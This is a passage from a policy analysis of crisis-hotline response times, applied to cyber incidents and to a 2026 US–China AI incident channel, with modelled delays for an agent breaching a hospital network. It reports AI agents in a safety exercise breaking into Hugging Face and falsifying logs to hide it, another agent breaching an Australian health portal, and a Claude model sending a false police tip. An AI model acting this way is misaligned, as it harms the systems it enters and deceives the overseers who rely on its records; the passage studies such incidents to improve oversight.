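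Christian Ruhl has proposed a text-only line between Washington and Beijing that, as Freeman and McFarland describe it, would let the recipient acknowledge a message without issuing a formal reply. They think a lower-level official could then offer "reassurance without commitment", and that text might suit a Chinese system that forbids individual officials to talk to foreigners in real time. Ruhl also argues that a text-only line would be easier to protect from damage in a war.

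How much authority an acknowledgement requires depends on what it contains.

| Message back to the sender | What the sender learns | Authority required |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic receipt | The text reached the terminal | None after installation |
| "Received and legible" | A person has seen it | A standing order to the duty officer |
| "Passed to the minister's office" | It is moving towards the decision unit | A standing order that also permits naming the office |
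| "Expect a reply by 8 p.m." | How long to wait | Consent from whoever controls the reply |
| "We have not raised our alert level" | A fact about the government's conduct | The same as for any substantive reply |

Only the first three are acknowledgements in the strict sense. The fourth takes no position on the message but commits the government to a deadline, and the last is a substantive reply, however short. The reassurance that Freeman and McFarland hope for is therefore limited, because a junior official can confirm that somebody is handling the message but not that the sender has nothing to fear.

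Even a receipt without an answer has some value. Suppose that after an hour of silence Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its message did not arrive, a 50 percent chance that Beijing is considering it and a 30 percent chance that Beijing is ignoring it. An automatic receipt rules out the first possibility, which raises the chance that Beijing is considering the message to 62.5 percent and the chance that Beijing is ignoring it to 37.5 percent. Washington can stop resending the message, but it has slightly more reason to take offence. A receipt that a person chose to send would be more encouraging, because a government that meant to ignore the message might not have sent one.

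CATALINK, now run by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, is a broader attempt to redesign hotlines. It aims to give nuclear-armed states a shared system that would keep working in a crisis. According to Taylor and Bean, its designers want portable, encrypted equipment that uses open-source technology and can connect more than two governments at once. The designers favour short text messages because these need little bandwidth and leave less room for misunderstanding or deception than video and other media. Taylor and Bean find this choice reasonable but want researchers to test it in simulated exchanges.

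CATALINK's multilateral design may be a drawback for China. Tong Zhao, a member of the project's working group on crisis communications, told Mishra that Beijing prefers private bilateral channels for substantive exchanges and uses multilateral forums for publicity. In a crisis with several rivals, China would probably want a separate line to each. CATALINK could still carry private messages between two governments, but each government would still have to decide who may answer.

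### Would a cautious official acknowledge anything?

For a junior Chinese official who fears being accused of foreign influence, even replying "received" means sending a message to Washington, so silence is safer unless a superior has ordered a reply. The official also can't know how the Americans will use the acknowledgement. They might announce that Beijing had received their warning, and the Chinese leadership would then have to explain why it had done nothing.

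Chinese personnel acknowledged American messages during the drone incident of 2016 and in routine calls on the Defense Telephone Link, even when no substantive reply followed. But the unanswered calls of March 2009 suggest that how staff handle routine calls is a poor predictor of how they will respond in a crisis.

The official is safest when acknowledging a message requires no decision. Equipment could return a receipt automatically, or a standing order could require the duty officer to acknowledge every message within ten minutes, so that the officer would get into trouble for staying silent. On the Chinese side, such a rule would fit most naturally in the telecommunications office that Zhao believes receives hotline messages first, since its job is to pass them on and it has no policy of its own to defend.

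Only the leadership could issue that order, and it might not want to. Fortune (2023) reports that Chinese leaders suspect Americans of using hotlines to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. An acknowledgement would record when they received the message, though it would not oblige them to listen to the excuse. An unanswered call leaves Washington unsure whether the message reached anyone with authority. Leaders who find that uncertainty useful have a reason to keep it, even if their duty officers would like permission to reply.

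## Do the findings hold for cyber incidents?

The findings about crisis calls hold only partly for cyber incidents. Equipment still causes very little of the delay, and acknowledgements still tend to come before substantive replies. But a government that finds an intruder in its networks may need months to identify them, so most of the delay comes before anyone sends a message. The government it contacts may also have ordered the intrusion, in which case it already knows who was responsible and has good reason to hide it.

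### Channels for cyber incidents

The United States and Russia agreed on three communication links for cyber incidents in June 2013. According to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, the two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical data about malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal inquiries about incidents of national concern. A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council if an incident turned into a crisis.

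These links require different levels of authority. A technician can pass on a sample of malicious software without taking a position on who wrote it. A formal inquiry implies suspicion, so a more senior official probably has to approve it. The voice line connected two officials senior enough to speak for their governments, Michael Daniel and Nikolay Klimashin. According to a statement published by The American Presidency Project, they also chaired a joint working group on the new measures. They had therefore met before they needed the line.

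The American arrangement with China grew out of law enforcement cooperation. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, partly to review how promptly and how well each side answered the other's requests for information and help. They added a hotline for disputes about those requests. In December 2016 the two governments reported that the hotline was working and that they planned to keep using it routinely. They don't seem to have published how many requests either side made or how long the responses took.

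The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include the United States and Russia, has a wider network. Its members accepted 16 non-binding cyber measures in 2013 and 2016, according to the OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*. Under one of them, each state should name a point of contact. About 60 percent had done so by 2015 and all but one have now, according to Helene Pleil's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, published by interface. Most states list a technical contact in a response team and a policy contact in the foreign ministry.

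The United Nations opened a global directory of national contacts on 9 May 2024, 11 years after a group of government experts first proposed such contacts. It began with 92 states (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026) and had more than 120 by October 2025 (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025). Using it is voluntary, and during the negotiations some governments objected to using it in any way to judge another state's conduct. The UN secretariat circulated a sample message form in March 2025, but member states have not yet agreed on a standard one. States can therefore look up whom to contact, but they lack the kind of agreed wording that makes missile launch notices quick to send.

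### The message of 31 October 2016

The best-documented use of these channels is an American warning to Moscow about interference in the 2016 presidential election. The table combines press reports from the time with The Washington Post's June 2017 reconstruction of events.

| Date in 2016 | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | The Democratic National Committee and the security firm CrowdStrike disclose an intrusion and blame Russian hackers | 0 |
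| 5 September | Obama warns President Vladimir Putin in person at a summit in China | 83 |
| 7 October | The US government publicly accuses Russia | 115 |
| 31 October | Washington sends a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 139 |
| 1 November | Moscow confirms receipt | 140 |
| After 8 November, election day | Moscow replies on the same link and denies the accusation | At least 147 |
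| 29 December | Obama announces sanctions and expels Russian diplomats | 198 |

The link that news reports called the "Red Phone" carried e-mail and attachments, not voice calls, according to NBC Philadelphia. Officials told NBC that the administration had never used it for a cyber incident before (The Independent). David Ignatius, the columnist who disclosed the message, wrote that it followed a template designed for crisis communication (*In confronting a meddling Russia, deterrence should come before detente*, Wiener Zeitung).

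The White House confirmed that it had contacted Moscow about attacks on state election systems, in a statement that The New York Times reported and Election Law Blog reproduced. The press credited the message to Obama, but it isn't clear from these reports who drafted it, which agencies cleared it, or why it went out 24 days after the public accusation. The government had decided whom to blame by the time it made the accusation, so attribution can't explain the delay that followed.

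Moscow took about a day to acknowledge the message and at least eight days to send a substantive reply. The acknowledgement seems slow for two offices that test their line every two hours, although a duty officer may have informally confirmed receipt earlier. The delay in the substantive reply is harder to explain by decision-making structure. Russian officials had been publicly denying the hacking for months, so another denial should have been easy to clear. Moscow avoided discussing the matter while it could still have affected the election by waiting until after the vote. It may also have thought the message didn't need an urgent answer.

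The message had no clear effect. Russia did not escalate before election day, but American officials would not tell Ignatius that deterrence had worked, and Russia may have had no further attack planned. WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen e-mails until the election. Officials also disagreed about the wording. Part of the message read "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace", and Ignatius's column quotes a description of it as very clear. emptywheel's *Now the Spooks Are Leaking Criticism of Obama's Sole Use* (2016) quotes an NBC report in which a senior intelligence official called the message "muddled" because it set no firm limit and threatened no specific consequence.

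### What the contact tests measured

The UN and the OSCE both test whether their contacts answer. The UN secretariat e-mails its contacts without warning and asks them to confirm receipt, a procedure known as a ping test. An official from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reported the results of the 10 December 2024 test at a meeting transcribed in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

| Result | Contacts | Share of all 281 |
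|---|---|---|
| Answered within 48 hours | 179 | 64% |
| Answered late | 22 | 8% |
| Did not answer | 67 | 24% |
| Missing from the official's figures | 13 | 5% |

The UN contacts only had to acknowledge a message, which is the easiest kind of answer, and they had two days to do it. In 1967, American staff usually got a translated hotline message to President Johnson within half an hour. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the UN contacts are diplomats or technicians with other jobs, and some messages may have gone to junk folders. The secretariat had also chosen a date close to the Christmas holidays, though a real attacker could do the same.

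Results by country look better, because most states have more than one contact. At least one contact answered in 92 of the 112 states then registered, or 82 percent. If each contact had failed independently and every state had two or three, only about four to six states would have given no answer, rather than 20. States with a single contact may account for some of the difference, but failures probably also cluster because colleagues work in the same office, take the same holidays or are listed in the same out-of-date directory entry.

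The secretariat is supposed to repeat the test every six months, but the December 2024 results seem to be the latest published, and they don't include how many hours each reply took. Dominioni gives the deadline as 24 hours rather than 48, apparently for the first test in June 2024. In March 2025 the UN also ran an exercise in which contacts exchanged information about a fictional incident during three-hour online sessions, but it doesn't seem to have published response times for that either.

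The OSCE has checked its network of contacts twice a year since 2016. In the simpler checks, contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details. In others, they have 48 hours to deal with an invented cross-border incident, which may require consulting other agencies. These exercises could show how much time consultation adds, but the OSCE secretariat reports performance anonymously, and the response rates and times do not seem to be public. The OSCE's *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact* describes the network as having "significant untapped potential", which suggests that states use it less than its nearly complete membership implies.

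Governments discussed the UN directory again in July 2026, at the first full session of the permanent UN body on cyber security. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia wanted to improve the directory and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, Argentina's delegate argued that test messages were not enough and that states also needed the confidence to use the directory in a real incident. The transcript also records Vanuatu's complaint that the same handful of officials must run every channel its government joins.

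The day before, Kiribati described a related problem, which is that in a small administration every message takes up the time of the team defending the country's networks, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). None of the hotlines between large powers had this difficulty. The Soviet officials who answered Johnson, for example, did not also have to repair the equipment. When a small state is under attack, a reply may be slow because the only person who could write it is busy restoring a hospital's computers. Delegating authority or simplifying the approval rule would not help much in that case.

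### Months to name the attacker

Attribution means working out who caused an incident and whether a government ordered it. It is usually the longest stage. It has no real equivalent for a missile launch, which satellites can trace to a location within minutes. The table gives the time from an attack, or its disclosure, to a government's public accusation.

| Incident | Attack or disclosure | Public attribution | Days |
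|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of data at Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | United States blames North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 25 |
| Intrusion at the Democratic National Committee | 14 June 2016 | United States blames Russia, 7 October 2016 | 115 |
| WannaCry, malicious software that spread worldwide | 12 May 2017 | United States blames North Korea, 19 December 2017 | 221 |
| Attack on the Viasat satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | European Union, Britain and United States blame Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 |
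| Opening of a dam valve at Bremanger, Norway | 7 April 2025 | Norway's security service blames pro-Russian hackers, 13 August 2025 | 128 |

These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, and they exclude attacks that no government has attributed, so their average would understate the usual wait.

Even noticing an intrusion can take years. In May 2025 the Czech government blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for a campaign against its foreign ministry that had begun in 2022. Detection can be slow partly because an intruder can use legitimate tools already installed on a system, as interface explains, which leaves little malicious software for defenders to find.

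Governments also know who was responsible before they say so publicly. Obama confronted Putin a month before the US government openly accused Russia. The figures in the table therefore measure how long governments took to agree on a public accusation, and give only an upper limit on how long they took to identify a suspect.

In Washington, intelligence agencies assess who was responsible, and officials from several departments then discuss through the National Security Council whether to make the assessment public. The president can settle the question. The Justice Department can also identify attackers by charging them, which normally requires a grand jury indictment. In October 2016 the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence jointly issued the accusation against Russia. The FBI did not sign the statement, reportedly because its director, James Comey, thought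 the election was too close. His objection did not stop the statement, so he was not a veto player.

The European Union has more potential vetoes. Each member state decides for itself whom to blame, but statements on behalf of the whole Union and sanctions on hackers both require the agreement of all 27 governments. The Union imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, partly over WannaCry, more than three years after the attack and two and a half years after the American accusation. It had no legal framework for such sanctions until May 2019, so the delay is not a fair measure of how slowly the governments agree.

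The Viasat case suggests that requiring unanimity need not slow a response. The European Union and the United States blamed Russia on the same day, 75 days after the attack. They coordinated their announcements, so the United States may have been ready earlier and waited for its allies. But the European Union agreed faster than the American government, acting alone, had in 2016. Few members were presumably willing to object after Russia invaded Ukraine, which fits the approval model's prediction that a large body requiring unanimity adds little delay when its members already agree.

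Intelligence agencies may object to a public accusation because it could expose their sources, even if they agree with the policy behind it. After the Sony attack, outside specialists doubted the FBI's evidence against North Korea. Officials then told The New York Times that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks before the attack. This disclosure made the accusation more convincing, but it also showed North Korea where to look for American spying. An agency that wants to keep such access may prefer a vaguer or later accusation.

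Governments may also depend on companies for the first report. CrowdStrike named Russian hackers 115 days before the US government did. The International Chamber of Commerce told the United Nations meeting that businesses are often the first to identify and respond to new threats. A company can publish its conclusion without consulting allies or deciding on a response, which helps explain its speed. Victims can also cause delay by keeping an intrusion secret from their own government. China and the United States, among others, responded cautiously to proposals to add company contacts to the UN directory, according to Dominioni.

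A small country can shorten some of these stages with foreign expertise. Tonga's delegate told the United Nations session that foreign partners had helped quickly when hackers attacked the country's health system in 2025. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later attributed the attack jointly. The delegate credited relationships that predated the attack, but gave no dates that would show how much time they saved.

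### Deliberate attacks and cheap denials

Governments set up most hotlines on the assumption that both sides want to avoid a misunderstanding, but a state that has deliberately broken into another's networks may prefer a misunderstanding. Britain's delegate told the July 2026 session that a government might reasonably decide not to use the UN directory when an attack was clearly part of a deliberate state campaign. The delegate added that the directory does not limit a state's right to accuse another in public, apparently to forestall a complaint that the accuser should have written privately first.

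A quick denial of a cyber intrusion is also less useful than a quick explanation of a missile launch, because the other side can't easily check the denial. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a foreign government ordered an intrusion. An innocent government would certainly deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 95 percent of the time. After a denial, the chance of guilt falls only to 69 percent, whether the denial takes an hour or a month.

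Practical help is more informative. Suppose an innocent government would shut down the server used in the attack within a day 60 percent of the time, and a guilty one only 10 percent. If the server goes offline within a day, the chance of guilt falls from 70 percent to 28 percent. Speed matters here because a guilty government could use a delay to finish the operation and remove evidence before cooperating. The US–China police channel and the 2013 link between response teams suit this kind of exchange better than a leaders' hotline, if the officials who receive a request can act on it.

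Some cyber incidents involve misunderstandings. Malicious software can spread beyond its target, criminals can route an attack through a third country, and a defender may mistake spying for preparations to sabotage a power grid. An early explanation could prevent retaliation in such cases. But officials can't always tell at first whether an incident is accidental or deliberate, so they may not know how far to trust the explanation.

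### Which findings carry over

The finding about equipment holds most clearly for cyber incidents. E-mail arrives in seconds, yet more than a third of the UN's contacts did not confirm receipt within two days. The distinction between acknowledgements and substantive replies also holds, although only the 2016 exchange provides dates to support it.

Delegated authority should work for technical data, since a response team can share the address of a malicious server without accusing anyone. Response teams already do this routinely, often through informal channels, according to an international association of such teams that addressed the United Nations meeting. Delegation should work less well for warnings and denials, which raise the question of blame. A standard UN form would help states share the facts of an incident, but it could not settle in advance whether a government was willing to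 name another as responsible.

The evidence on approval rules is weaker. Published attribution dates combine the time investigators spent on evidence with the time officials spent arguing about what to do, so they can't show how much delay a veto added. To separate the two, a researcher would need the date when the agencies first told their leaders who was responsible. Unwillingness to answer probably matters more than in incidents involving missiles and ships, because the government being asked has more often caused the incident on purpose.

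A government could save time by asking a question before it has identified the attacker. The 2013 agreement allows for this, since it describes the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers' cyber messages as inquiries, and an inquiry needs less evidence than an accusation. But asking would also reveal to a guilty government that the victim has discovered the intrusion. Defenders often watch intruders quietly for a while to learn what they have reached, and an early message could prompt the intruders to hide or to do damage before they lose access. So a government may have a good reason to delay even when its officials agree and the line is open.

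## Do the findings hold for AI incidents?

Most of the findings should hold once a government knows about an AI incident, but finding out may take longer than agreeing on a message. An AI incident is a harmful or unauthorised action by an AI system, or a serious failure of such a system. A private company usually runs the system, so the company has to notice what happened and tell its government before any official can warn another country. Missile tests and naval collisions did not involve this step, because the forces involved reported to their own commanders.

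### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a notification system. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) reports that the system could include warnings about rogue AI systems anywhere in the world. Each government might also tell the other when an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack.

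The published agreement is much shorter. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, in which the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same commitment but uses the term "AI". Both texts also announce a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

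The Chinese list mentions the planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately. An accident involving a military AI system could fall under either arrangement, and a duty officer would need to know which one to use.

Neither text defines an incident, names an office on either side or sets a deadline for a reply. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described the arrangement as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. This description sounds more like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers than a leaders' hotline.

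The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). By the next day, only China had given an official account of the meeting, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted.

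Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would cover far fewer cases. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. On 28 November TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

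The Shenzhen meeting added a principle about military decisions but no public detail about the incident channel. By early December, neither government seems to have announced what would trigger a message, who would staff the channel or whether it had opened. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis. If the channel opens, routine use may keep its equipment and translators ready, but, as with the Defense Telephone Link, it wouldn't give anyone permission to speak.

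### How long companies took in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking part in a safety exercise. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an investigation in August, so a detailed public account was available within two months of the event.

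The Australian government later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. This is the nearest precedent for the US–China channel because an American company's software entered a foreign government's system. But Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the intrusion. VOA's account gives the order of events but no dates, so it doesn't show whether the company or the victim noticed first, or how long either waited to tell the other.

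The delay in the third case is clearer. In July a Claude model, made by the American company Anthropic, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and it did no known harm. Anthropic disclosed the incident publicly on 9 October, 70 to 100 days later, depending on when in July the model sent the tip. According to Fortune, the police called the two months the company took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

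Those two months combine two delays with different remedies. If Anthropic's staff spent most of that time finding the tip among a very large number of model actions, better monitoring would have helped. If they found it quickly and then spent weeks deciding what to tell the police, the company had a clearance problem like a government's. Engineers, lawyers and executives may all want to read a report that admits a mistake before it goes out, and the approval model applies to them as well as to diplomats.

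A serious incident would presumably get more attention than a spam tip, so two months is a poor estimate of the response time for an attack on a hospital. But the known cases may also make companies look faster than they are. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) writes that some recent intrusions became known only because companies reported them. Incidents that companies didn't notice or didn't disclose are missing from the record, just as unanswered hotline calls are.

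### Legal deadlines

Governments have begun to set time limits for companies. The table compares four sets of rules. The European limits come from a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Chinese limits come from general rules on cybersecurity incidents.

| Rules | Who reports | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | State emergency services office | 15 days after discovery |
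| The same law, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The state government | 72 hours |
| European Union's code of practice | Companies that have signed it | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
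| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Network operators | Cyberspace and other authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

The time limits for companies start when an incident is discovered, or at a similar moment, so none of them shortens the time it takes to notice one. The definitions can also exclude an event that another government would want to know about. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If an AI agent entered a foreign hospital's network and hurt nobody, the 15-day limit might never apply.

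California may pass the AI incident reports it receives to the federal government but doesn't have to, so they may not reach the officials who would write to Beijing. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to create such a duty have stalled in Congress. A White House agreement with the industry commits companies to find and fix safety problems but sets no reporting deadline. The administration's new "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report AI incidents to the government, but it has no regulatory powers of its own.

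China's time limits are much shorter, but they mainly apply to the organisation whose network is affected. A Chinese hospital would have to report an intrusion within hours. It is less clear that a Chinese AI company would have to report an agent that had caused trouble on somebody else's network. Lee and Hedlin add that the Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies but divides oversight of AI among several bodies, including the cyberspace administration, the industry ministry and the science ministry. A report might reach one of these bodies quickly but be delayed while officials decided who should take it to the leadership.

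The difference between the American and Chinese rules could itself create a problem. If an American agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might hear from the hospital on the first day, while American officials were still waiting to hear from the company. Chinese officials could then ask a question that no American official could answer, and might take the silence as a sign of guilt.

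### An agent in a hospital network

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. One example was a hospital forced to close because an AI system had attacked its network by accident. Suppose the hospital is in China and the agent belongs to an American company, whose test environment it accidentally left. Response time runs from when the agent enters the hospital's network to when Washington receives a substantive reply to its warning.

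All the times in the table are assumptions. The 48 hours for noticing the incident is a guess, and the 72 hours for reporting it matches the New York limit. The seven hours for American approval come from the earlier model of five officials who must all agree, without the time for redrafting. The 18 hours for Beijing's reply is halfway between the 12 and 24 hours that Holliday estimated for Chinese silence in past crises. The second case changes only the decision units: one duty officer in each capital approves the message in 1.25 hours. The third changes only the company's reporting time, to the 24 hours that California allows when danger is imminent.

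| Stage | Starting case | One duty officer decides in each capital | Company reports within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company notices the incident | 48 h | 48 h | 48 h |
| Company tells Washington | 72 h | 72 h | 24 h |
| Washington approves a warning | 7 h | 1.25 h | 7 h |
| Transmission and translation, both ways | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Beijing approves a substantive reply | 18 h | 1.25 h | 18 h |
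| **Total** | **146 h** | **123.5 h** | **98 h** |

Changing both decision units saves 22.5 hours, or 15 percent of the total. Faster reporting saves 48 hours, or 33 percent, without any change in either government. The gap is wider if the aim is only to warn Beijing, because the time China takes to reply no longer counts. A duty officer in Washington then saves less than six hours, about an eighth of what faster reporting saves.

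Under California's ordinary 15-day limit, the total would rise to 434 hours, or about 18 days, and the company's report would take up 83 percent of it. With both reforms, the total would fall to 75.5 hours, almost two-thirds of which would be the time the company takes to notice the incident. Monitoring that halved that time would save another 24 hours, slightly more than the change to both decision units would save.

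The result reverses if the company already reports within 22.5 hours, because faster reporting then can't save as much time as delegation by the governments. It also reverses if Beijing takes much longer to reply. With a wait of five days, as after the Belgrade bombing, replacing both decision units would save 124.5 hours, compared with the same 48 hours from faster reporting. But an angry leadership probably wouldn't let a duty officer answer at all, so most of this saving is unlikely in practice.

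Beijing may also learn of the intrusion first. Suppose hospital staff find the agent after 24 hours, tell the authorities four hours later, and Beijing sends an inquiry eight hours after that. Washington could acknowledge the message within minutes, but if it had to wait for the company to notice and report on the original timetable, Beijing would get a substantive reply nearly 92 hours after asking. Faster reporting would cut this to less than 44 hours, while a duty officer in Washington with authority to answer would cut it only to about 86 hours.

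Washington could ask each large AI company whether any of its agents had contacted the hospital's network. The company whose agent had done so would then know what to search for. If it found the answer in six hours and told Washington immediately, Beijing's wait would fall to 14 hours. American approval would take up half of that time, so the decision unit would matter again. An early question from Beijing could therefore save more time than either reform in the table, provided Washington had a point of contact at every company and Beijing was willing to ask before it accused anyone.

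A reply based on a company's records would also be more convincing than a bare denial. The records might show when the test began, what the developer had told the agent to do and when staff stopped it. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face case make such records less credible. To convince a foreign government, a company would need records that its agents could not alter, and perhaps an outside evaluator to confirm them.

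### Triggers and staff

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before a channel could work, each government would need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The channel would probably also need dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

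Technical staff could shorten several stages. They would know which records to ask a company for, and they could exchange server addresses or code samples without settling who was to blame, as computer emergency response teams already do. But they might have little authority to discuss intentions. A Chinese engineer who received an American notice would still have to send it to superiors before anyone could respond to its political meaning, as in other crises.

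Triolo's threshold for sending a notice is much lower than Chan's. Unauthorised access to a website happens far more often than the shutdown of a hospital, so a low threshold would produce frequent notices, which would give staff practice and make each notice less alarming. It would also force governments to disclose many embarrassing failures that did no harm, which might make them reluctant to use the channel at all. A higher threshold avoids this, but somebody has to judge how serious an incident is before sending a message, as under the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

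Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction makes sense for deciding how a government should respond, but it would be awkward as the first line of a form. The receiving government often can't tell at first which kind it faces, and the sender may not know either if a company has only just reported the incident. A first notice could list what officials can observe, such as the affected network, the time of entry and whether the agent is still active. Attribution, which can take months in cyber cases, could come in a later message.

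Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and quoted by The Straits Times, raised the same difficulty: if AI agents reached sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. Two years before the agreement, Christian Ruhl proposed a text-only line for AI incidents, which would partly meet this need by allowing a quick acknowledgement. In the hospital example, though, the line would affect only the one hour for transmission and the wait for an acknowledgement, not the 120 hours before Washington knew what to write.

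Sisson also thinks communication should reach the two leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. One reason for this exception, according to Al-Sayed, a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, is that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences, which might include cyberattacks. A duty officer should not decide alone what to say in such a case, but could still send a first notice while somebody woke the president.

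Secrecy is another obstacle. A rival that receives a notice about an escaped agent learns how capable the agent is and how badly its developer controlled it, and the notice may point to a weakness in the victim's network. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Trump has also made clear that he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China. Launch notices reveal very little for a similar reason. An AI notice could leave out the model's name and the method of entry, but if it left out too much, the victim couldn't find and remove the agent.

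Al-Sayed's main objection is to using the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model, because they carry notices about actions by states. A government that plans a missile test already has the facts and understands them, while a company holds the facts about an AI incident. She accepts that the Centers let rivals clarify dangerous actions, and that agreeing on a short format might make governments think through the technical and organisational questions. But she concludes that the model is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

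The hospital example supports much of Al-Sayed's argument, because the company's two stages take 120 of the 146 hours. But "pointless" goes too far, since the Centers' methods would still help when a company reported promptly, the victim noticed first, or a government ran the AI system itself. She also describes American companies as only encouraged to give the government access to their models. State laws in California and New York go further on incidents, but their definitions are narrow and the reports they require don't go directly to Washington.

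An incident channel could take pressure off companies. Al-Sayed worries that a focus on communication between states would obscure failures that developers are responsible for. A government that had just assured a rival that an intrusion was an accident might prefer not to investigate the company too publicly. But officials who had to answer Beijing's questions would have a strong reason to demand better records from American companies. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the duty to report comes before the channel opens.

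### Software that acts faster than a reply

A channel staffed by people can't interrupt a conflict between machines that is over in seconds. Tom's Hardware reports that before the September summit, the two governments were concerned that one country's AI system could respond to a provocation without human consideration, a system on the other side would respond to that, and the exchange would escalate too quickly for anyone to intervene.

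If two automated systems each answered the other's last move within ten seconds, they could make 162 moves in 27 minutes, the time the fastest American reply took on the hotline in June 1967. Even a duty officer who answered in one minute would be six moves behind. Delegating authority to the officer doesn't solve this problem, because the officer still has to read the message.

The military understanding that Bessent described could help by slowing the exchange. If a person had to approve every move and took ten minutes each time, the two sides would make only two moves in the same 27 minutes. A fast reply might then arrive in time to prevent the third. The requirement would slow the exchange only if the person really considered each decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in the VOA report on Shenzhen that commanders under pressure might come to rely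 on machine recommendations. He also pointed out that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an adversary, which gives it a reason to keep human review short.

The understanding also leaves out most of the 2026 incidents, which involved company agents rather than weapons. An American official who answered Beijing's call about an attack on a hospital would have to wait for the company to shut the agent down. Much like the Russian officers at Khasham, the official could talk but not stop the attack. A standing telephone link between the government's duty officer and each company's operations staff might therefore help as much as the line to Beijing.

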